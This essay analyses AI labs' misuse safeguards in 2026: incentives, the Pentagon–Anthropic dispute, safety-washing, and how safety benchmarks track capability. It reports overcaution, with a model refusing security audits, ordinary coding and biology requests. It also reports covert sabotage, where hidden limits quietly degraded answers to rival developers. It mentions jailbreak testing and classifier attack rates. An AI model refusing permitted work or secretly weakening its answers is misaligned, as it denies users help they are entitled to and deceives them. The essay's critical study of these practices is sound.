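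OpenAI also revised its rules while deciding about Astra. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, after it had paused some Astra work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release under the framework. Changing the rules after the break-in was sensible, since the old ones had required too little of models in testing. But outsiders could have more confidence in the decision if OpenAI had set the standard for Critical models before it had such a model to sell.

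OpenAI has since added more safety checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. It also confirms that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company is also developing safety cases for training runs.

Anthropic's change was more controversial. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if those measures were not ready. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

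The new policy separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. This suggests Anthropic made the change because the world may not be any safer if one lab stops and its rivals continue. GovAI partly defends the revision, arguing that honesty about such constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. It adds that whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

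GovAI's argument is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken the pledge, but a pledge can affect a budget long before anyone tests it, because managers plan around it. If a launch will stop without a certain classifier, they hire people a year ahead to build it, but if the launch may go ahead anyway, they can cut the classifier when money is short.

There is little sign so far that this happened to Anthropic's misuse work. Four months after dropping the pledge, the company had doubled its cyber safeguards staff for Fable 5 and released the model with classifiers strict enough to annoy customers. Anthropic may no longer have needed the pledge to build misuse safeguards, because customers, regulators and its reputation gave it enough reason to. They give it less reason to fund misalignment research, which may therefore have lost more when Anthropic dropped the pledge.

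OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another lab releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other lab. These conditions are stricter than a general right to keep up with competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

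## Where do the incentives stop or turn against safeguards?

Labs have the strongest reasons to pay for misuse safeguards when the attacker is an outsider who brings in little revenue and whose crime would embarrass the lab. Those reasons weaken when a safeguard blocks paying professionals, or when it should restrain a powerful customer or the lab's own chief executive. They also weaken when users can download a similar model without safeguards, and when nobody can trace the harm to a particular company. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company kept two limits on the use of its models and lost its military business.

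### Blocking the people who fix software

Within a day of Fable 5's release in June 2026, people who look for software flaws complained that they couldn't use it for their work. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collects examples from the cryptocurrency industry. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, and its owners want to find the flaws before thieves do. Joseph Delong, who runs the company Colossus Pay, said Fable refused outright to audit one. Another developer found it too sensitive even for building an ordinary app. A biologist said the model switched her to the older Opus 4.8 before she could greet it.

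Programmers outside security had trouble too. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that a request to find unused code could trigger the switch to Opus, as could words such as "unsafe" in a project's files. The programming language Rust has "unsafe" as a standard keyword, so a classifier that reacts to the word will flag a lot of harmless code.

These complaints show who was affected, but not how often, because people whose requests went through had no reason to post about it. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers, because a session can contain many requests. If the safeguards flagged one request in a thousand,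 they would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 50 requests (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The complaints also don't show whether rival models blocked less. Finding out would require testing every lab's model on the same harmless requests.

Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A lab might choose this if it expects to lose far more from a dangerous answer than from a wrongly blocked request. If a dangerous answer cost the lab $1M on average and a wrongly blocked request cost it $1 in goodwill (both figures are invented), the lab should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. At a chance of one in 100,000, it would block 99,999 harmless requests to stop one dangerous one. Sending blocked requests to Opus also reduces the goodwill lost through mistakes, since the customer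 still gets some kind of answer.

The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which can come from blocking too much as well as too little. If an auditor misses a flaw because safeguards kept the best model from looking for it, a thief may find it later and steal from the people whose money is in the contract. Trusted access reduces this problem, but app developers who don't think of themselves as security professionals are unlikely to apply.

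Anthropic also limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed this policy the day after launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In an apology reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. It called its choice to hide the safeguard the wrong trade-off. That seems right, because complaints are one of the main things that stop a lab from blocking too much, and users can't complain about false positives they don't notice.

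### The Pentagon's demand

A security tester who dislikes a lab's safeguards can complain or cancel a subscription, but the US government can do much more. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government's dispute with Anthropic developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200M. The usage policy for this work allowed more than the one for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision.

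In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The argument about reliability concerns mistakes more than misuse. The one about surveillance does concern misuse, although the Pentagon would not call a lawful use misuse.

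On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The judge later observed that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

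Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, a senior Pentagon official wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

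OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Amodei reportedly told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, and the court did not examine the claim. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that the Pentagon reportedly asked other AI companies for the same freedom. However, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department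 of War*.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August, the California judge ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but read this law as concerning what a supplier does, not why. The ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's work, including contractors' work for it, but not out of the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November,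 according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the evidence that Anthropic was a risk to national security included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025. Claude refused some of its scientists' requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. These refusals were false positives of the kind that annoyed biologists in June.

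The Pentagon was reasonably worried, because officers who rely on a model during an operation need to know beforehand what it will do. A senior official said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but it does not justify barring a defence contractor from using Claude to write marketing material.

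The original $200M contract mattered little to Anthropic financially. Spread evenly over two years, it was worth $100M a year, about what the company took in on an average day in the first half of 2026. The threat to its business with other customers was much larger. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that it lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that sum. The company still raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A company that size could afford to keep two restrictions, but a start-up that got most of its revenue from defence contractors probably couldn't.

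Anthropic's refusal was not a rejection of military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to describe a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But Anthropic accepted a large loss that it could have avoided by signing, which is evidence that its values affected the decision. It may also have thought that it would lose staff and customers if it gave in.

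### Safeguards against customers and executives

The layers that stop an outsider from attacking a hospital work poorly against a government customer. Suppose an agency wants to use Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' messages and location records. It has already passed every access check, since the Pentagon itself gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. The monitoring software scores each request for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't shut the model down once the Pentagon has it. The model might refuse because of its training, but the appeals court has treated refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier. The only other protection is a contract clause, and Anthropic has no direct way to find out if the customer breaks it.

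The two rulings give labs little reason to build anything stronger. Anthropic's inability to access or alter a model after delivery helped its case in California, but in Washington the majority counted the restrictions it trains into Claude against it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and, in theory, through updates was enough for the court. A lab that wants government contracts will conclude that it should make its limits as easy as possible for the customer to ignore.

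In the budget rule, such a safeguard has a negative R, because the lab may lose a customer over it. It also does little to reduce L. A company that helps with unpopular but lawful surveillance may lose some staff and public goodwill, but regulators are unlikely to fine it for doing what the government asked. A scandal is also less likely because the work is secret. By contrast, a lab that bans a ransomware gang loses a few subscriptions, and governments approve of the ban.

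In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that this kind of misuse needs stronger limits, calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". But voters did not choose Amodei, and if a lab can overrule an elected government on surveillance, a less scrupulous lab could do so for worse reasons. Legislators could set the limits instead, and then a supplier would have to enforce only the law. Until they do, someone has to decide about uses that nobody foresaw, and the Pentagon's terms would give that decision to the Pentagon.

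Chief executives are even harder to guard against, because they can approve or reject the budget for the safeguard, and the people who would notice misuse work for them. Labs pay for access controls against most insiders because an engineer who steals a model costs the company a fortune. But if a chief executive wanted to use an unreleased model to read a critic's private messages or influence an election, they would probably have access to a version that hardly ever refuses, because labs need one for testing.

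Some protections would be cheap. A lab could record every use of its most capable models, including by executives, and give board members or an outside auditor access to the records. OpenAI already monitors every use of Astra as an agent, though it built that system to watch the model rather than the staff. The extra cost would be small compared with that of classifiers. The bigger obstacle is that executives would have to accept supervision that no customer is asking for. Shareholders have some reason to demand it, since a chief executive who committed crimes with the company's models could destroy the value of their shares. But they are unlikely to press for protection against something that isn't publicly known to have happened.

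### What is a four-month lead worth?

A criminal who can't get past a lab's safeguards can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. He can train it to stop refusing, and no company can read his requests or close his account. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

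Legitimate users can also switch to other models. While Fable was suspended in June, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the US government to reverse the suspension. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2. They were objecting to a government order, but a lab that blocks too much can drive the same people to the same alternatives. The jailbreak that prompted the order was also of little use to anyone with access to open models, because weaker models matched its results in Anthropic's tests, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models.

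Open models reduce the good that safeguards do without much reducing a lab's reason to have them. If a criminal gives up on Claude and uses an open model to attack a hospital, the hospital is still harmed, but nobody blames Anthropic. The lab has avoided its own loss, which is the only loss the budget rule includes. However, safeguards can lose the lab more revenue when open models are available, because customers who can get similar help elsewhere have less reason to put up with false positives.

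A delay of a few months can still prevent a lot of harm if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model would let criminals carry out 20 serious attacks in its first two months, and defenders fix flaws quickly enough to halve that number every two months afterward. There would be 20 attacks, then 10, then 5 and so on, or 40 in all. If safeguards keep criminals from using the model for four months while defenders keep fixing flaws at the same rate, the first 30 attacks never happen. Criminals then get an open model of equal ability and carry out the remaining ten. Another two months of delay would prevent five more.

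This only works if defenders have the model during the delay. Trusted access is supposed to give them that access, but the June order took Mythos away from defenders too. If they can't use the model, the four months mostly postpone the attacks.

Delaying misuse helps less in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Still, if every new generation of models had safeguards, criminals would always be about four months behind the most capable models. That would give governments some time to see what a new model can do before everyone has an equivalent without safeguards, though not enough time to build a vaccine factory.

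### When nobody can trace the harm

Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to cheat 200,000 people out of $1,000 each, for a total of $200M. If each loss has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being traced to the lab, which then pays in full, the lab's expected cost is $200,000. A scandal over fake images that did $5M of harm and was certain to be traced to the lab would cost it 25 times as much, although the fraud did 40 times as much damage. If labs followed the budget rule strictly, they would spend according to how traceable a harm was as well as how severe.

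The cases so far fit this only partly:

| Harm | Severity | Can outsiders trace it to a lab? | What labs have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of real people | Serious for each victim | Easily | xAI had two or three safety staff for Grok before the scandal and added blocks after it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could kill thousands | Perhaps, after a long investigation | Anthropic and OpenAI have strict thresholds, and Anthropic runs dedicated classifiers |
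| Cyberattacks | Can be very costly | Seldom | Anthropic doubled its staff on this problem before Fable's launch |
| Fraud | Small per victim, large in total | Seldom | OpenAI bans accounts it finds |
| Political manipulation | Unclear, possibly large | Almost never | OpenAI stopped setting a threshold for persuasion in 2025 |

Labs fund safeguards against severe harms even when those harms are hard to trace, mainly because capability thresholds cover them and governments focus on them. If traceability mattered most, xAI would have spent more on preventing sexualised images, and Anthropic would have spent less on preventing cyberattacks. Traceability may matter more for harms that the thresholds leave out, such as persuasion. Few people will ever learn that a chatbot helped change their vote, and persuasion gets correspondingly little attention.

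But manipulation is also hard to measure. A lab can check whether an answer contains working malware, but not whether a political message unfairly changed someone's mind. Fraud is similar, since a romance scammer may ask only for an affectionate letter, which many honest users also want. So labs may neglect these harms because they can't tell when a safeguard works, rather than because they expect to escape blame. We can't tell from these five cases which explanation is right.

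Labs partly control how easily misuse can be traced to their models. If a bank gave a lab the text of a scam message, the lab could search its records for the conversation that produced it. That would help the police, but the victim could then sue the lab. The lab couldn't search conversations from customers with zero data retention, and searching everyone else's would seriously intrude on their privacy.

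Courts could also make labs pay without tracing each loss to a particular lab. In a few cases, American courts have divided liability among drug makers by market share when patients couldn't tell whose pills had harmed them. If AI-assisted fraud cost $1 billion a year and one lab's models accounted for 30% of the relevant use, that lab would owe $300 million, a liability large enough to justify many anti-fraud safeguards if they reduced it. But the drug makers' pills were chemically the same, while chatbots differ in how easily fraudsters can use them. Dividing liability by market share alone would charge a careful lab as much as a careless one of the same size, so neither would gain much by improving its own safeguards.

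## Is misuse work a form of safety-washing?

Misuse work is mostly not safety-washing, if the term means presenting work as reducing serious AI risk when it mainly serves another purpose. Classifiers and account bans stop some people from getting help with crimes, and a lab can't get the same result just by building a better model. However, the label fits part of one safeguard that Anthropic released with Fable 5.

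Critics accuse labs of safety-washing on several grounds. Some think labs present product improvements as safety improvements. Others think that misuse work crowds out misalignment work, that warnings about misuse are advertising, or that safeguards disguise commercial aims. A lab could be guilty of any one of these without being guilty of the others.

### Where the word comes from

Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in a post of that title on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He modelled it on "greenwashing", in which a company misleadingly presents itself as environmentally friendly. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements that feature it, though Scholl warned that his source was hostile to the company. His AI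 example was a company that planned to train models to operate all kinds of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project did more harm than good, but said he knew it only from its website.

Scholl thought greenwashing was sometimes useful. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some hotel owners sincerely care. But he suspected that hotels would care less about wasting water if water were cheaper.

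A 2023 forum post, *Beware safety-washing*, warned about companies that say "safety" when they mean other things the public wants from an AI, such as not being hateful. One reader agreed that companies would do this but argued that it is harder to identify than greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but it is hard to say objectively that a lab is doing AI safety wrong when nobody knows the correct approach. This objection is weaker for misuse safeguards, because outsiders can at least test how often a jailbreak works.

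### Better models presented as safer ones

Suppose a lab trains a larger model, and it scores higher on a benchmark (a standard test) that researchers describe as a safety test. The lab announces progress on safety, although it only made the model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how many safety benchmarks would allow this.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including maths problems and medical exam questions. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between the models, which statisticians call the first principal component. It captured 71% of the variation between the models, so one number per model was a reasonable summary of ability. They got generally similar results with 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that makes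 a chatbot.

They then ranked the chat models by ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%.

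A higher score always means a safer model in these results:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Handling deliberately tricky language questions (ANLI) | 82% |
| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
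| Not repeating the user's own opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −43% to −28% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −88% to −81% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general ability. A lab could improve its scores on these just by spending more on training.

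A lab couldn't use the jailbreak benchmarks to present a more capable model as safer, because more capable models did slightly worse on them, if anything. The correlation between capability and safety is even more negative for weapons knowledge, but this is less surprising. WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, scored so that wrong answers count as safe. More capable models get more answers right on most exams, so a strong negative correlation was almost guaranteed. Still, it means a lab can't use this test to present a more knowledgeable model as safer.

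The relabelling charge is therefore a bigger problem for alignment work than for misuse work. The largest group of lab papers that Delaney and colleagues counted was mainly about human preferences, and benchmarks of those preferences mostly measure ability. The same is true of two datasets used to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, whose scores had correlations of 78% and 89% with ability. Some misuse work is open to the charge too. A lab could cite a higher score on ANLI, an older kind of robustness test, as evidence that its model resists attackers when the model has only become better at reading.

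Correlation with capabilities is an imperfect test of safety-washing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero. The jailbreak results also come from only 26 models. Even if jailbreak resistance were unrelated to capabilities, a sample that small would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −28% about one time in six. The results are enough to distinguish jailbreak resistance from a benchmark with a correlation of 80%, but not to show that more capable models are easier to jailbreak.

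Jailbreak resistance can also correlate highly with capability when the safety work is real, because the labs with the most money may both build the most capable models and pay for the best refusal training. OpenAI's Astra was more capable than Sol and refused far more cyber jailbreaks, partly because OpenAI had worked on its refusals. If Ren and colleagues repeated their study with models from 2026, they might find such a correlation even though the safety work was real.

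It is better to test the same model with and without the safeguard. Anthropic did this in 2025, when its classifiers cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The model's ability was the same in both cases, so the improvement can't be a gain in ability relabelled as safety. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Early researchers on robustness in image recognition used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues also say that Google DeepMind presented a score as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part of the benchmark only for comparison.

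These are good reasons to design benchmarks that a model can't pass just by being more capable, but they don't justify rejecting a published comparison that held the model fixed.

### Does misuse work take resources from misalignment work?

Some people who are very worried about misalignment consider misuse a distraction. Ren and colleagues quote a blunt version of the argument that nobody knows how to control AGI (AI with roughly human-level general intelligence or more), so everyone dies no matter who builds it, and "there's little point to worrying about bad actors". They list it among dubious arguments about robustness research.

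The argument depends on near-certainty that misalignment will end everything whatever anyone does about misuse. If the chance is 30%, misuse safeguards still matter in the other 70% of cases, and they can protect hospitals and bank accounts in the meantime. At 99%, nearly all their value would come from the harm they prevent before the end. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% could still reasonably want the next $10M to go to misalignment research, but that is a disagreement about which work is more urgent, and a lab that chooses differently isn't misleading anyone.

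The displacement claim is that a lab would do more misalignment work if it did less misuse work. That is plausible if the company has one fixed budget for safety. But the classifiers for Fable 5 let Anthropic sell the model to the public, so the money for them could just as well have come from the product budget. If Anthropic had cancelled the classifiers, it might have spent the money on data centres or advertising instead of misalignment research.

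Staff are harder to replace than money. Anthropic moved people from various teams to work on Fable's cyber safeguards. If 20 of them had been studying deception and returned a month later, the company delayed some misalignment research. If they never returned and nobody took over their projects, misuse work displaced misalignment work. Personnel records could show which happened.

An outside researcher could look for the effect by comparing labs. The export-control order of June 2026 gave Anthropic a sudden reason to spend more on misuse and gave its rivals a weaker one. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's misuse staff then grew from 100 to 160 and its misalignment staff from 100 to 105, while similar rivals increased their misalignment staff from 100 to 115. The comparison would suggest that Anthropic would have had about ten more misalignment staff if it hadn't expanded its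 misuse staff. But one company is a small sample, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which could have affected its hiring.

The public evidence so far doesn't establish that misuse work displaces misalignment work. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it strengthened its defences against both misuse and misalignment. The two can therefore grow together, though the misalignment work might have grown more without the misuse work.

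Misuse work could also lead people to overlook misalignment. A journalist who reads that testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak may conclude that the lab has safety under control, and never ask about deception. If labs were trying to create this impression, their public documents would probably cover misuse much more than misalignment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives more space to alignment than to misuse. Its alignment assessment takes up 119 of its 319 pages. The chapters on cyberattacks, harmful requests and agent safety, plus the section on chemical and biological weapons, take up 57, and some of those pages cover other subjects, such as mental health and political bias. Page counts reveal little about spending, but they are better evidence of what a company chooses to show. However, few customers read 119 pages on alignment,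 and most news about Fable was about its cyber abilities and what it refused to do.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether good results on misuse reassure people about misalignment. Researchers could give a few hundred officials a summary of a model's safety tests, including good jailbreak results in a random half of the copies, and ask how much misalignment testing they would require before release. If the officials who saw the jailbreak results asked for less testing, this version of the displacement charge would have some support.

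Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. A press excerpt that the institute republished as *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports her view. On this view, classifiers for biological weapons are one of the distractions from current harm. The paper counts by Strauss and colleagues and by Silva partly support her, since they show little research on harm from everyday use. But the counts don't show that labs would have studied everyday errors if they had worried less about weapons. Labs already have a commercial reason to reduce errors, because customers notice them.

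### Warnings as advertising

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company gets rules that serve its own interests. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

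Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose post had prompted the accusation, called it "perplexing". He replied that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei had also rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company too. But agreeing with the administration on other matters doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings were sincere.

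The content of the laws is a better answer to Sacks, though it only weakens his accusation about start-ups and doesn't disprove it. California had enacted SB 53 only weeks earlier, and most of its duties, like those in New York and Illinois, fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A ten-person start-up has almost nothing to do under these laws, so they would be a poor way for Anthropic to burden small rivals. They could still deter people from investing in a start-up that hopes to become large, and rules that are a small expense for a giant may be very expensive for a company that has just passed the revenue threshold.

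Events in 2026 also count against the capture theory. Anthropic had warned for months about the cyber abilities of its Mythos models, and the government's harshest order then applied to Anthropic's products. This doesn't prove that the company never had a capture strategy, since the strategy could have backfired.

Warnings could also attract customers directly. If a lab announces that its model can break into almost anything, a bank's head of security may see both a danger and a reason to buy. Goldman reports that Anthropic initially considered Mythos-class models too dangerous to release, then put Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. A critic can reasonably find the timing convenient. Anthropic says it had finished guardrails good enough for a public release, and the timing fits either explanation.

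Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains why even an honest warning can sound like a sales pitch. Labs use new models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months in advance, so they often warn about progress that nobody else can see. Ordinary users judge by the chatbot they have and don't understand the alarm. When the same company spends billions building the next model, critics see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing".

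Both an honest lab and one that exaggerates could give this explanation. They are easier to tell apart after a model's release. If a lab says in March that its next model will find flaws in well-protected software, outside testers can check in June whether it does. Lab leaders who want to be believed should make specific predictions with dates. A warning that "this technology could be very dangerous" is nearly useless because no result would contradict it.

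Holding back a product also makes a warning more credible, since the lab loses sales. But a short delay may create enough excitement to make up for the lost sales, so a delay of several months or a cancelled release is more convincing than a two-week delay.

### Can a classifier protect a secret the model doesn't know?

Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, makes a more technical objection to one of Anthropic's safeguards. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she regards the company's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, Anthropic's classifier has nothing to protect.

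This is a strong objection to any claim that only the classifier prevents Claude from revealing secret bomb designs. The classifier may still be worth running as a precaution. Nobody at a lab has read all of the model's training data, and a model may be able to combine harmless-looking public facts into something more useful. Anthropic's latest classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs, so even a small chance of such a leak could justify them. But the company should then describe the classifier as a cheap precaution against something unlikely.

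The objection is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where much of the relevant science is public and the difficulty is using it. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, ten chemists with PhDs worked on a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model provided significant uplift. The resulting plans looked plausible but still depended on untested physics and on making the agent in larger quantities, problems the model couldn't solve. Without special prompting, the model also struggled to produce approaches beyond the published literature. The test suggests that a model can help considerably without access to secret information, though ten people are far too few to estimate how much.

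Another test used a harmless task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team had the model, so we can't tell how the generalists would have done without it. Even if all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance.

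Anthropic doesn't clearly benefit from exaggerating the results of these tests. An alarming result makes the model look powerful, but it also means the company has to add classifiers that annoy biologists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, though it called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It still restricted Fable's help with advanced biology.

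In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, Khlaaf also said the company was showing that it was "open for business" by abandoning the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. If she is right, Anthropic valued the pledge only while it helped sales. The more charitable explanation is that a lab can't do much good by stopping alone. One test would be a safeguard that costs Anthropic a lot of money and that rivals agree to adopt too. Anthropic would keep its word if its concern had been stopping alone, but would look for a way out if it cared only about sales.

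### The hidden limits on rival developers

Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's limits from users. These limits weakened its answers to people who wanted help developing the most advanced language models, for example with the systems that train a model across thousands of chips. They did not apply to distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities), which had a separate safeguard that was visible from the start.

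Willison (2026) reproduces the original description from the system card. Anthropic could rewrite the user's request before the model answered it, or use a "steering vector", which changes the numbers inside the model to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. It could also train the model slightly further to make it less effective at these tasks. The user would get an answer that looked normal. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

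Anthropic gave a safety reason for the limits. It feared that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. But in the system card's section on model welfare, Anthropic also calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" and notes that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science" and therefore "anti-safety". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. He argued that this would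 let the most advanced lab extend its lead.

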